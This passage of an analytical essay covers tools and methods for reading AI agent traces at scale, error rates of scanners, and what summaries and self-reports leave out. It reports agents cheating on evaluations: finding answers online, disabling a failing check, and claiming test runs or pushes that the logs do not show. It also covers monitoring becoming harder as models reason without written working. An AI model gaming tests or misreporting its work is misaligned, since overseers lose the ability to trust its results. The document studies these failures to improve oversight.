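The software assigns each answer to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats until the groups stop changing. If *k*, the number of groups, is too low, some groups will combine problems that an analyst might want to keep separate.

With agent traces, the set question might be why each run stopped. The answers "the tests timed out" and "the test suite ran past its limit" would probably be grouped together, although a search for either phrase would miss the other. An analyst could then count the runs in the group and check how many succeeded.

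The procedure is cheap for short records. Tamkin and colleagues estimate that processing 100,000 conversations costs $48.81, or about a twentieth of a cent each. To test Clio's accuracy, they generated 19,476 artificial conversations on known topics. Clio put 94% of them in the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. But conversations written to fit a category are probably easier to sort than real ones, and a conversation's topic is easier to recognise than, say, whether an agent had a good reason to abandon its plan.

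Grouping can also reveal patterns that even a careful reader would miss in a single record. For example, Clio helped Anthropic find a network of automated accounts using Claude to write spam for search engines.

To protect users' privacy, however, Clio discards any group with too few accounts or conversations. A safety team looking for a single dangerous run would need a tool without this minimum. Another model then grades each remaining summary from 1 to 5 for privacy, according to *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how private details can be extracted from such summaries.

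*Introducing Docent* (Meng, Huang et al., 2025) describes a tool for agent traces from the research organisation Transluce. The user enters a question, such as whether the agent ever needed the internet and failed to connect. A language model checks each trace and writes a short description of anything that matches. In Docent's original version, a large model proposed groups for these descriptions and a smaller one assigned each description to a group, without using vectors. Clicking on a summary opens the relevant part of the trace.

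Transluce's *Search and clustering* no longer recommends that version as the main way to use Docent. Users now tell a coding agent what they want to know, and it writes a script to do the analysis. In an example from Transluce's *Analysis Plans*, the script selects 100 traces and makes a separate model call for each. A final call groups the 100 answers. Users can inspect the script and approve each step before it runs. But the final call receives only the answers, so it cannot recover anything an earlier call left out.

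### Building a scanner in seven steps

With all of these tools, people still have to decide what is worth looking for. Dubois and colleagues' seven-step method is mainly a way to make that decision carefully before using a scanner, which automatically checks every trace for a stated pattern. They illustrate it with Inspect Scout, an open-source tool that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built with the company Meridian Labs. AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* describes ready-made scanners for refusals, failed commands and signs that a model has recognised a test.

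| Step | What the analyst does | The refusal example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Define the purpose | State a broad question | Can we trust the low scores on Cybench? |
| 2. Prepare the traces | Put them in one format and remove incomplete runs | A database of 1,247 traces from four models |
| 3. Explore | Read some by hand, then try searches or a language model | Reading turned up refusals, some of which a keyword search missed |
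| 4. Refine the question | Choose something observable | Did the agent refuse, openly or by avoiding the task? |
| 5. Develop a scanner | Write definitions and try them on a few traces | Four categories, tried on 10 traces and then 20 |
| 6. Validate it | Compare its labels with a person's | 400 labelled runs |
| 7. Use the results | Follow up individual cases or do statistics | Count each model's refusals |

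The refusal scanner gave a language model definitions, rather than keywords, for four kinds of behavior: trying the task in earnest, refusing at first but then making real progress, avoiding the task without saying so, and refusing throughout. Dubois and colleagues had the scanner read whole traces because stopping at the first refusal would have misclassified agents that later complied.

In early trials, the scanner sometimes continued the cybersecurity task in the trace instead of classifying the trace, so the researchers rewrote the scanner's instructions. They also warn that scanners sometimes report things that are plainly not in the trace. Requiring a scanner to cite the relevant messages reduces these false claims and makes its other claims quicker to check.

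### What machine reading has found

Several of the clearest findings concern faults in the tests. Meng and colleagues used Docent to examine GPT-4o's attempts at 79 tasks from InterCode, a set of fairly easy cybersecurity challenges. Docent grouped the reasons the agent got stuck, and many involved missing software. The researchers then searched again for the programs the agent had tried to use. After they installed 14 packages and switched on network access, the success rate rose from 68.6% to 78%.

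Meng and colleagues credit the packages with this improvement in their summary, as do Kirgis and colleagues in a later account. But at least one task had failed because there was no internet connection, so network access must have contributed too.

The agent still failed 11 tasks every time. The researchers went through these themselves and found that four were broken. Two required the agent to look at images, which its harness didn't allow. The third required it to identify the owner of an internet address, but the owner had since changed. The fourth had an error in its answer key. With small hints or corrections, the agent solved five of the other seven. In one case, it only needed a reminder to look at a file named "hidden".

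Reading a trace can suggest a cause, but testing that cause requires another run. Docent can restart an agent from an earlier point with something changed. In AgentHarm, Claude refused to help with plagiarism after receiving an error message that included the word "benchmark". When the researchers removed the word, Claude no longer refused. In Cybench, a search for "unintended shortcuts" found a task that Claude had solved by reading the answer in a configuration file. With the answer removed from the file's contents, Claude failed all ten further attempts.

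In *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, describes using language models to search its own traces for cheating. Three models read each trace alongside a list of known ways to cheat, the score and the intended solution. Each rated its confidence that the trace showed cheating from 1 to 10, and CAISI reported cases where the average rating was at least 5. The models spotted shortcuts more reliably when given the intended solution, according to NIST, CAISI's parent agency.

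Hamin and Edelman report in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* that the search found GPT-5 had solved Cybench challenges three times by finding the answers online, and an older model, o3, had done so once. In another test, GPT-4o was supposed to make a server unresponsive by exploiting a particular flaw, but it did so by sending the server endless random data instead. The model o4-mini passed 5 of 498 software tasks with code that satisfied the tests but would not have properly solved the problem. In one of these, it disabled the check that was failing.

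People confirmed every successful case, though CAISI acknowledges that the search could have missed others. Unsuccessful attempts to cheat seemed to be much more common. Every model tried to guess the answer to at least one Cybench challenge, but none succeeded, so these attempts would not have shown up in the scores.

Kirgis and colleagues found that half of the 50 tasks in τ-Bench Airline, a simulated customer service test, were faulty. Nine had answer keys that conflicted with the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. Across 13 models, agents completed an average of 20.8% of the tasks in all five attempts. This rose to 40.0% when the researchers excluded the faulty tasks.

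Given these averages, agents could have completed at most about 2% of the faulty tasks in all five attempts. This low rate fits the diagnosis, but it is partly because the researchers started their search with tasks on which fewer than 5% of attempts had succeeded.

They also used a language model to find conversations in which the simulated customer talked the agent into breaking the airline's rules. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had similar scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times more likely to give in.

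Some useful checks don't need a language model. AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* reports on 6,390 runs by agents built on nine models. Two agents used tools in fewer than half of their turns, although their instructions required a tool call in every turn. Software can count these calls directly. Other findings depended on what the agents wrote. One agent refused in 10% of its attempts, and several often gave up on difficult tasks. In about 30% of their messages, those agents said, in effect, that the task could not be solved.

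Most of these searches were for failures or cheating, but the same tools can help people study normal work. In τ-Bench Airline, for example, Docent found two conversations in which Claude gave a customer a $100 voucher that the rules didn't allow, in one case as condolence for the death of the customer's wife. An analyst would want to know about such violations even in runs that passed. Transluce's *Docent Agent* suggests comparing failed and successful runs of the same task, then checking whether avoiding a particular failure helped the successful runs.

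In most of these cases, the language model produced a lead that a person could check by reading a few steps or running the task again. A false lead therefore took time to check but did not have to end up in the results. Checking matters because Docent's summaries often contained false positives, as Meng and colleagues acknowledged in 2025.

### Finding where a run went wrong

The hardest test for a model is to find errors without being told what kind to expect. On TRAIL, which Deshpande and colleagues published in May 2025, the best of the eight models tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro, named both the right step and the right type for 11% of the errors that annotators had identified. It scored 18% on traces from GAIA and 5% on the longer ones from SWE-bench. The SWE-bench traces were too long for three of the eight models to process.

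*Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026) reports that a purpose-built system had reached 62% and 64% on the same two sets by May 2026. A newer model that was simply given a whole trace did no better than the models from 2025. TRAIL has only 148 traces, and developers have been able to study them since 2025, so a system designed with TRAIL in mind might do worse on unfamiliar traces.

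General-purpose models also struggle in newer tests. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, asked six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, to find the first mistake in each run. The best accuracy was 26.8% for software engineering and 32.3% for computer use, and accuracy fell as traces got longer. Larger models did no better, though models stronger than these six have since come out. Two people who independently marked the first mistake agreed with a kappa of 0.73, so vague instructions alone don't explain the models' low scores.

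Rahman and colleagues then trained a small model, Scout (unrelated to Inspect Scout), on human labels. It found the first mistake in a trace more accurately than all six larger models. It also worked on scientific tasks, which were not in its training data. They used Scout to pick the best of several attempts at each task, which raised an agent's success rate on Terminal-Bench from 81.8% to 90.2%.

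An approximate location may be enough if a person is going to read the trace. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) describes a system that came within five steps of the critical error in 72.8% of runs. A person who read about five turns either side of the step it picked, as Dubois and colleagues advise, would usually find the error. Asking the same language model directly 40 times and taking the most common answer identified the exact step in only 29.56% of runs.

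Counting near misses can also make a method look better than it is, because a margin of five steps on either side covers 11 steps, more than a third of a 30-step run. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports that GPT-4o, now an old model, came within two steps of the error in 18% of TRAIL traces, which averaged about 32 steps. A random guess would come that close about 16% of the time (5 ÷ 32), so the model did little better than chance.

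Labels for types of error can also depend on the model that assigns them. Rahman and colleagues had two Gemini models classify mistakes that people had already located. The models' agreement (kappa) was 0.66 with ten broad families of error, but only 0.30 with 88 specific types. A chart of the most common specific failures might therefore look quite different if another model had classified them.

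Models do much better when they have a precise requirement to check. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) describes Sauron, a tool that makes a language model support each verdict with specific evidence. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to track their spending and update a report, and the agent replies that it has done so. One requirement is that the report's total for Amazon purchases must match the account data. Sauron finds $1,147 in the report but $1,832.48 in the data the agent retrieved, so it marks the requirement as unmet. A separate step checks each claim against its source before the claim can count towards a verdict.

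To test Sauron, the researchers planted faults in 637 traces and compared each with a clean version. Sauron detected 97% of the faults and raised false alarms on 2% of the clean versions. On 100 personal-assistant runs, its F1 score was 0.96. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and is high only if a tool finds most of the real problems with few false alarms. A tool that judged only the agents' final responses scored 0.65, which is another reason not to rely on self-reports.

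Checking the 100 runs cost $297.69, or about $3 each. At that price, checking the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's 21,730 runs would cost about $65,000, more than the $40,000 it cost to produce them. Somebody would also have to write the requirements, which averaged 26 per run in this test.

Kirgis and colleagues argue that a model can judge traces well even if it is unreliable as an agent, because looking for a specific behaviour is easier than acting sensibly over thousands of steps. Sauron's results support this. Rahman and colleagues' results suggest that the argument doesn't extend to open questions such as where a run first went wrong.

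### When the behaviour is rare

Even an accurate scanner's flags can be mostly wrong if the behaviour is rare. Suppose a team has 20,000 traces, and in 1% of them the agent deleted a failing test. The scanner catches 80% of these cases and wrongly flags 5% of the other traces. It would then flag 160 real cases and 990 other traces, so about 86% of its flags would be wrong. The 1% rate is realistic, since CAISI's five cases among o4-mini's 498 software tasks are also about 1%.

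| | Agent deleted a test | Agent did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 160 | 990 | 1,150 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 18,810 | 18,850 |
| Total | 200 | 19,800 | 20,000 |

Two measures describe the result:

precision = correct flags ÷ all flags = 160 ÷ 1,150 ≈ 14%

recall = correct flags ÷ all real cases = 160 ÷ 200 = 80%

Only about one flag in seven is right. The scanner is still very useful, because a person reading traces at random would find about one case per 100 traces. At half an hour per trace, checking the flags would take 575 hours, while reading the whole collection would take 10,000 hours.

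Reducing false alarms would save more work than improving recall. Catching every case would add 40 correct flags, while cutting the false alarm rate from 5% to 1% would remove 792 wrong ones. At Sauron's rates on the planted faults, the team would get 590 flags, of which 194 would be right and the other two-thirds would still be false alarms.

Flags are also a poor measure of how common the behaviour is. The scanner flagged 5.75% of traces, nearly six times the true rate. If the team knows the scanner's error rates, it can correct for them:

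true rate = (share flagged − false alarm rate) ÷ (recall − false alarm rate)

(5.75% − 5%) ÷ (80% − 5%) = 1%

The correction is very sensitive to small errors in the assumed false alarm rate. The team would estimate that 1.7% of traces contained the behaviour if it believed the rate was 4.5%, but only 0.3% if it believed the rate was 5.5%. The same problem could distort a comparison of two agents, because an agent whose writing style sets off more false alarms would appear to misbehave more often.

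Missed cases are harder to measure than false alarms. The team will find the false alarms as it checks the flags, but the 40 misses are spread among 18,850 unflagged traces. If someone reads 200 of those traces at random, they will find 0.4 misses on average and have about a 65% chance of finding none.

Finding no misses in 200 checks of unflagged traces would prove little. As a rule of thumb, after *n* checks with no misses, the 95% upper limit on the miss rate is about 3 ÷ *n*. For 200 checks, this is 1.5%, or about 280 missed cases in the unflagged traces. If there were that many, the scanner would have caught only 36% of all cases. To find even ten misses, the team would have to read about 4,700 unflagged traces on average, which would take more than 2,000 hours.

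To learn more about what a scanner misses, Dubois and colleagues suggest starting with a broader one. A team worried about agents looking up answers online could first flag every run that used the internet, then label those runs by hand. Cheating should be much more common among them than in the full collection, but the method works only if the broader scanner rarely misses the behaviour. The team could also add artificial examples, as Sanayei and colleagues did, though a scanner that catches planted faults may miss real ones that look different.

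How much error is acceptable depends on the question. Kirgis and colleagues give the example of an agent that deletes databases. They advise designing the scanner to miss as few cases as possible, because deletions should be rare enough for people to check every flag. An analyst who wants to know whether a behaviour makes success more likely has to limit both missed cases and false flags, because either can distort the comparison.

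### Human labels and changing definitions

All these calculations require an estimate of the scanner's error rates, which comes from comparing its labels with people's. Dubois and colleagues recommend choosing traces from every category, including traces the scanner did not flag, and hiding the scanner's answers from the labellers. One careful labeller may be enough for an objective question, such as whether a command failed, but Dubois and colleagues want several for matters of judgement. They also recommend repeating the whole comparison whenever a team changes the model behind its scanner.

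In this test, the refusal scanner achieved an F1 score of 0.998 for detecting whether the agent refused, and chose the right one of the four categories 99.0% of the time. The description lists GPT-5 as the scanner's model but gives results for Claude Sonnet 4, so it is unclear which model achieved them. One researcher did the labelling, on the grounds that refusals are fairly easy to recognise.

Kirgis and colleagues asked the harder question of whether each airline task was faulty. They compared their own judgements with those of two models and with a separate human review by a team at Amazon.

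| Reviewer | Tasks flagged, out of 50 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon team | 24 | 83% | 80% |
| GPT-5 | 35 | 66% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33 | 73% | 96% |

The models found nearly all the faulty tasks but also flagged many sound ones. Their measured recall may be too high, because Kirgis and colleagues checked the tasks by hand after getting a first set of verdicts from the models. The human reviewers disagreed with each other on 9 of the 50 tasks, so a model that disagreed with their verdict may not have been wrong.

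Precision was this high only because half the tasks were faulty. GPT-5 wrongly flagged 12 of the 25 sound tasks, or 48%. If only 1% of tasks had been faulty, with the same error rates, about 2% of its flags would have been correct. A team that validates a scanner on a balanced sample therefore has to recalculate precision for the fault rate it expects in practice.

People's definitions can also change while they are labelling. While reviewing the refusal scanner's results, Dubois and colleagues noticed agents that gave up, claiming that the task was unsolvable or that something was wrong with the computer environment. They rewrote the definition to count this as an indirect refusal. The score of 0.998 had measured how well the scanner applied the old definition, so they could not have learned from it that the definition was too narrow.

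Kirgis and colleagues make such changes part of their method. They begin with a general question, read examples to find out what might confuse a scanner, and gradually turn the question into precise conditions. Their rule for faulty airline tasks grew into a five-step procedure. A run counted as evidence of a faulty task only if the agent had failed, complied with the airline's policy and reasonably followed the customer's instructions, and if a fault in the test best explained the failure.

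A team that keeps revising its definition to fit the same labelled traces will eventually get a good score on them, even if the scanner doesn't work on other traces. Kirgis and colleagues therefore recommend doing the final comparison on traces that weren't used for the revisions. If a definition changes, people may also have to relabel earlier traces. Dubois and colleagues suggest giving scanners an "other" category for cases outside the current definitions, so that people can read them.

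The revised definition of refusal may need another exception. If an agent correctly declared one of the four broken InterCode tasks unsolvable and stopped, the scanner would count that as a refusal.

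## What does a condensed trace leave out?

The label "refusal" would cover both an agent that gave up too soon and one that correctly recognised a broken task. An analyst would need the trace to tell them apart. Summaries, charts and scores also leave things out, and readers usually can't tell what is missing. When Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared agents' self-reports with their tool calls, the average report referred to about one action in eleven, although that figure depends heavily on how they counted.

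### One successful run, condensed three ways

In an invented example of what a condensed trace can leave out, a shop owner asks an agent to add up last month's orders in euros and save a report. The shop's written instructions require the agent to compare the total with the bank statement.

| Step | What the agent does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the shop's instructions | Finds that it must compare the total with the bank statement |
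| 2 | Opens the orders | 1,204 orders in three currencies |
| 3 | Requests exchange rates from an online service | The request times out |
| 4 | Waits and tries again | The rates arrive |
| 5 | Writes a script to convert the orders | Script saved |
| 6 | Runs the script | Fails because a package for reading spreadsheets is missing |
| 7 | Tries to install the package | Fails because the agent lacks permission |
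| 8 | Uses another program to save the orders as plain text | Text file saved |
| 9 | Rewrites the script to read the text file | Script saved |
| 10 | Runs the script | A total of €84,310, and a warning that the script left out three orders with no date |
| 11 | Tries to open the bank statement | The file needs a password, so the agent moves on |
| 12 | Saves the report | Report saved in the right folder |

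Suppose the agent ends with this summary: "I converted all 1,204 orders to euros and saved the report. The total is €84,310. I also resolved a connection problem and a missing package." An analysis tool labels the run "recovered from a tool error". An automatic test, which checks only for a report with a total, passes the run.

| Detail in the trace | Summary | Label | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
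| The retry (steps 3 and 4) | Kept, without the cause | Merged with the workaround | Dropped |
| The workaround (steps 6 to 9) | Changed: the agent never installed the package | Merged with the retry | Dropped |
| The three missing orders (step 10) | Contradicted by "all 1,204" | Dropped | Dropped |
| The skipped comparison (step 11) | Dropped | Dropped | Dropped |
| The total (step 10) | Kept | Dropped | Reduced to "there is one" |

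All three leave out the skipped comparison, which is probably what the owner would most want to know. Lack of space doesn't explain the omission, since mentioning it would have taken only one more sentence. The claim about 1,204 orders is worse than an omission, because the script converted only 1,201.

### How much self-reports leave out

To measure omission in real work, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had a language model list the claims in the final message of each SWE-chat session. They matched each claim to at most one tool call. Simple rules handled claims that named a file or command, and a language model handled most of the others.

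omission = 1 − (tool calls that match a claim ÷ all tool calls)

The shop agent's claims match steps 4, 8, 10 and 12, so its omission is 1 − 4 ÷ 12, or about 67%. The figure would be the same if the agent had admitted skipping the comparison instead of mentioning the connection problem, because the measure weights every step equally.

Across 5,115 sessions, average omission was 90.6%. The median session had 59 tool calls, and the median report made four claims. Since each claim could match only one call, a report with those numbers could cover at most:

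4 ÷ 59 ≈ 7%

The median session covered 5.1%, or about three-quarters of that limit. This comparison of medians is rough, but it suggests that the omission figure largely reflects report length. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich acknowledge that a report covering every action would be as long as the log. The limit of one match also undercounts the actions that broad claims cover. A developer who reads "I renamed the function everywhere" learns about perhaps 20 edits, but the measure counts only one.

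The second measure, recoverability, is meant to capture how much of the work a reader could reconstruct from the report alone. The reader in this test was a language model. It listed the types of action that each report implied, choosing from six: reading, writing, running commands, using the network, organising tasks or other agents, and anything else. The researchers compared its list with the number of actions of each type in the log:

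recoverability = 2 × matching actions ÷ (actions listed + actions taken)

The average score was 0.20 and the median 0.14. A long session also limits the score, even for a reader who makes no mistakes. In a session with 59 tool calls, a reader who listed one correct action for each of four claims would score 2 × 4 ÷ (4 + 59), or about 0.13.

The researchers had also told the model not to add actions that a competent agent would plausibly have taken. People do add such actions, so they might recover more than the model did. For example, a developer who learns that an agent fixed a function can assume that it opened the file first. But the score doesn't depend on what each action was about, so a reader who correctly guessed "30 reads, 20 commands and 9 edits" would get a perfect score without knowing which files the agent had read.

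How much a report omits is a poor guide to which sessions a team should check. In sessions where the developer later changed or removed some of the agent's code, the omission rate was only 1.6 percentage points higher, after controlling for session length and the number of actions and claims.

### When the agent departs from its plan

Many agents state a plan before they act, so Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich could examine whether agents' reports resemble the plan more than the work. They turned the plan, the log and the report into sequences of action types. They then compared pairs of sequences using the longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest series of types that appears in both in the same order, with gaps allowed.

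divergence = 1 − LCS(plan, log) ÷ length of plan

repair = [LCS(report, plan) − LCS(report, log)] ÷ length of report

Divergence is zero if the agent took every planned type of action in the planned order. Repair is above zero if the report resembles the plan more than it resembles the log.

In the 2,327 sessions with all three records, median repair was exactly zero, so reports did not generally lean towards the plan. But repair rose with divergence, with a rank correlation of 0.55 (1 would mean both measures ranked the sessions in the same order). Reports tended to resemble the log more when agents followed their plans completely, and the plan more when agents departed furthest from it.

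This finding matters for people who read only the plan and the final message, as one developer in the interviews about oversight did. If it is right, the plan and the message may match most closely when the agent did something other than what they describe.

The measures are too coarse to settle this. Suppose the shop agent had planned to read the instructions, fetch the rates, write the script, run it, check the bank statement and save the report. Its divergence would be zero, because the failed attempt to open the bank statement still counts as reading.

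Part of the correlation may also arise because both measures use the log. For example, an agent might plan to read, edit and test a file, and then do all three. If it makes the edit from the command line, the software classifies the edit as running a command, so the edit appears in the plan and the report but not in the log. Divergence and repair would then both be one third, even though the agent followed its plan and reported its work accurately.

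Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that adjusting for the lengths of the three sequences made little difference to the result, but this adjustment would not remove errors in classifying actions. Someone would have to read a sample of the high-divergence sessions and check whether their reports describe the plan.

### Claims with no action behind them

A report can also contain things that are missing from the trace. A language model judged whether any action in the log supported each claim, and the researchers then judged 99 of the same claims by hand without seeing its verdicts. The model judged 67% of these claims to be supported, while the researchers judged 36% to be. Their agreement was only slightly better than chance (kappa = 0.185).

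The model's errors mostly favoured the agent. It accepted 37 claims that the researchers rejected, and rejected seven that they accepted. For this reason, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich drew no conclusions from the model's estimate that 35.3% of all claims lacked support. Because of the same leniency, some of the matches used to calculate the 90.6% omission rate were probably wrong, so the true rate may be a little higher.

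The 64% figure does not measure how often agents' claims are false. The sample left out claims that simple rules could settle, and it deliberately covered each kind of verdict. An unsupported claim can also be true. One agent reported that all tests passed, but its log showed only searches through the test files, with no test run. The tests might well have passed if the agent had run them. Other claims are harder to excuse, such as a report that changes had been pushed to a shared repository when the log contained no push.

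Developers do notice some of these claims. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to find episodes in 20,574 coding sessions where a developer corrected or objected to what the agent had done. Of 16,118 such episodes, 22.58% (about 3,600) involved an inaccurate self-report, so at most 18% of sessions contained an episode of this kind. Episodes of all kinds became less frequent between February 2025 and April 2026, but inaccurate self-reports made up a growing share of them.

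This evidence is only partly independent, because more than a quarter of the sessions also came from SWE-chat. It also excludes false reports that the developer believed, or noticed but corrected without comment.

### How detail goes missing

Condensing a trace means choosing what to keep, and a sensible choice for one purpose can be a poor one for another. In *Reducing Cost of LLM Agents with Trajectory Reduction*, a 2025 study of how to shorten an agent's working record, a language model replaced a long list of test results with the note "individual test lines omitted; mostly PASSED" and kept the one test that failed. That is all an agent needs to fix the failure, but an analyst can no longer find out from the condensed trace whether a particular test ran.

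Sometimes the instructions for a summary call for leaving information out. *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) includes guidance to drop "how a conclusion was reached" once the summary contains the conclusion. But the researcher in Suh and colleagues' example, whose agent had thrown out partly correct answers, needed to know how the agent reached its conclusion.

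Researchers can also leave text out before a model reads the trace. To make long sessions manageable, Tang and colleagues kept only the beginning and end of long agent turns. They allowed 5,000 characters per turn in short sessions and as few as 500 in very long ones, so the longest sessions lost the most text. This suited their question because they kept everything the developers wrote. It would work poorly for a study of workarounds, because an agent is likely to run into trouble and recover in the middle of a turn.

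An analyst also can't assume that a model will make the same choices each time it summarises a trace. When an agent's history becomes too long for its model to process, the harness often replaces most of it with a summary, a step called compaction. *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026) reports that compaction removes 90% to 99% of tokens and that repeated compactions may keep different information. If the summaries of two similar agent runs differ, the agents may have worked differently, or the summariser may only have kept different details. *When Summaries Distort Decisions* (2026), a study of financial analysis, cites research in which language models' judgements of what was important only weakly matched people's.

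Labels lose detail by merging unlike cases. "Recovered from a tool error" covers both the time the shop agent just repeated its request for exchange rates and the time it found another way to read the orders because a package was missing. The same label would also fit an agent that got past an error by deleting the check that raised it. Adding labels helps only if somebody knows in advance which differences will matter, and the models in Rahman and colleagues' study already disagreed about narrow categories.

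Prose summaries also turn events into a story. *Beyond Compaction* (2026) argues that when compaction produces a narrative, it loses the record of where each conclusion came from, so the agent can't reconsider its reasoning. In the shop agent's summary, the word "resolved" makes a timeout, a permission error and a detour look like two problems with two solutions, so a reader has no reason to ask how the agent read a spreadsheet without the package.

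Finally, a team may never store most ordinary traces. Teams often sample traces to save storage, and they may be tempted to keep every failure but only a small share of successes. Suppose 9,000 of a team's 10,000 runs pass, and the team keeps all the failures and a random 1% of the passes. It will have 1,000 failed traces and about 90 successful ones. If agents skipped a required check in 5% of the passing runs, the team will have kept about four or five of those 450 traces.

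The team can still estimate how common skipped checks are by counting each stored success 100 times, although an estimate based on five cases will be imprecise. It has less hope of learning about anything rarer. If an unusual workaround appeared in ten of the passing runs, the chance that the team kept none of them would be:

0.99¹⁰ ≈ 90%

Unlike summarizing, sampling keeps each selected trace complete. The other methods also do less harm if the team keeps the original traces and links to them. *You don't need long context* (2026) applies this idea to agents, with the example of coin tosses. A fixed-length summary can't preserve the results of an unlimited number of tosses, so an agent that relies on one will eventually be unable to report some of them. An agent that can search its full history only has to look up the toss it needs. An analyst, though, has to suspect that something is there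 before looking it up, and nothing in the shop agent's summary would lead them to check step 11.

### What summaries add

A summary can also make a result sound more general than it was. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original scientific texts. Most of the models drew broader conclusions than the texts did, even when the researchers asked for accuracy. Three of them, including ChatGPT-4o, did so in 26% to 73% of cases.

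In a direct comparison, the odds of a broad generalisation were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries written by people. If 10% of the human summaries had this fault, about 35% of the models' summaries would. Developers have since replaced all the named models, and a scientific paper is very different from a trace. Still, a similar mistake could occur in a summary of agent runs, where "the agent worked around a missing package once" could become "the agent handles missing packages".

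Compaction allows a more direct test because researchers can compare the summary with the trace it replaced. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (Min and Chen, 2026) examined 667 summaries from agents doing everyday tasks in simulated apps, with 26,881 entries in total, or about 40 per summary. A model judged whether each entry had a source in the results the agent had received or in the previous summary.

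| Section of the summary | Entries with no source |
|---|---|
| Exact identifiers, such as names and numbers | 3.4% |
| Constraints and rules | 11.1% |
| Decisions | 21.0% |
| Tasks still to do | 67.7% |
| Requests from the user still to answer | 86.1% |
| All entries | 17.9% |

These percentages are upper limits, because the judge was inclined to find no source when in doubt. An entry with no source may still be true. The user's original instructions did not count as a source, so an entry that correctly repeated the user's request could fail the test. A plan for the next step has no source because nobody has carried it out yet. The figures still suggest that names and numbers survive condensing fairly well, while much of the rest is the summariser's own interpretation. A reader who trusts a whole summary after checking a few numbers would be judging it by its most accurate part.

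Some of those interpretations changed what the agent did. In one task, the user wanted to send a friend the film titles the friend had asked for. In the summary, this became an instruction to send the list of films, and the agent sent every title it had, including ones the friend did not want. Min and Chen traced 35 failed runs to the action that caused each failure. In 29 of them, the agent was carrying out an entry in the summary, and 25 of those entries had no support in the earlier results or contradicted them.

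The paper does not report how often successful actions also followed unsupported entries, so the 29 cases alone can't show that such entries make failure more likely. Better evidence comes from deleting the unsupported entries, after which agents were 2.1% to 8.9% more likely to solve a task in all three attempts.

Invented restrictions and permissions seem to be much rarer. Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, gave two small open-weight models office and coding tasks with a separate list of what they were allowed to do. Their summaries included a nonexistent restriction in 1.2% and 2.4% of cases, and a nonexistent permission in 0.1% and 1.3%. The true rates may be higher, because Chu's AI readers checked only summaries that a simple rule-based filter had flagged, and people who checked a sample found more problems than the AI readers did.

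One of these restrictions was an overgeneralisation. An agent had asked to publish to "release notes for version 4.2", and the system rejected the request because that was the wrong target. In its summary, the agent wrote that it probably needed approval to publish any release notes, although it didn't. Chu restarted the run four times from that summary, and the agent asked for approval every time. It never asked when the sentence was corrected. In another case, a manager had approved a change and then withdrawn the approval, but the summary mentioned only the approval.

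Even a low error rate can matter in a long run, because each summary becomes the starting point for the next. If 2.4% of summaries contained an invented restriction and the errors were independent, a run with ten compactions would have about a 22% chance of at least one. An analyst reading the later steps might conclude that an agent that kept asking for approval was cautious, when the cause was a single invented sentence in a summary. The analyst could recognise the mistake only by reading the steps before that summary.

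Condensed lessons from past runs can similarly mislead agents. *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (2026) describes web tasks that agents completed without such lessons but failed with them. In some cases, a lesson implied that an item should exist or an action should work, and the agent didn't check. These are selected failures, so they don't show whether the lessons did more harm than good overall.

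### Reasoning that never reaches the trace

Even a complete trace lacks any reasoning that the agent never wrote down. Only 670 of the 5,851 SWE-chat sessions (11.5%) contained any recorded reasoning, and the median entry was 40 characters long, which suggests that the harness stored summaries instead of the original text.

Recent models may leave even less to record, because they can solve harder problems without writing out their working. According to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, AISI's tests found that GPT-6 Astra could solve maths problems without any written working that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. For the best earlier model, the equivalent was problems that would take the student about six minutes. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make agents possible to monitor are weakening.

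## Does learning from normal work need the detail that condensing removes?

Analysts can't recover reasoning that an agent never wrote down, but they choose to discard far more when they condense a trace. This may do little harm if they only want to check one result, but people who study normal work are looking for the retries, detours and compromises that summaries tend to leave out. Research on pilots, air traffic controllers and hospital staff suggests that analysts need this detail to decide what to count and to find out why people acted as they did. Once they know what to count, they can learn a great deal by counting. Hardly anyone has studied whether the same is true of AI agents.

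### The argument for studying success

*From Safety-I to Safety-II* (Hollnagel, Wears and Braithwaite, 2015) makes the case for learning from normal work in health care. In the traditional approach, which it calls Safety-I, safety means that as few things as possible go wrong, so investigators look for what failed and try to fix it. In Safety-II, safety means that as many things as possible go right, so investigators also have to explain ordinary success.

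The argument for studying normal work starts from the fact that instructions never cover every situation. Some publicly funded health systems have more than 2,000 policies officially in force, and a hospital that tried to apply them all continuously would come to a halt. Staff therefore adjust their work to make up for missing time, materials or information. These adjustments usually succeed, but occasionally several combine to cause harm. On this view, whatever went wrong in an accident has probably gone right many times before, and investigators can't understand the accident until they know how the work normally succeeds.

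Simple arithmetic supports part of this argument. Suppose an agent replaced a missing program with another one in 60 of 100 failed runs. An analyst who read only the failures might decide that such substitutions are dangerous. But if the agent also made one in 5,940 of 9,900 successful runs, then:

failure rate with a substitution = 60 ÷ (60 + 5,940) = 1%

failure rate without one = 40 ÷ (40 + 3,960) = 1%

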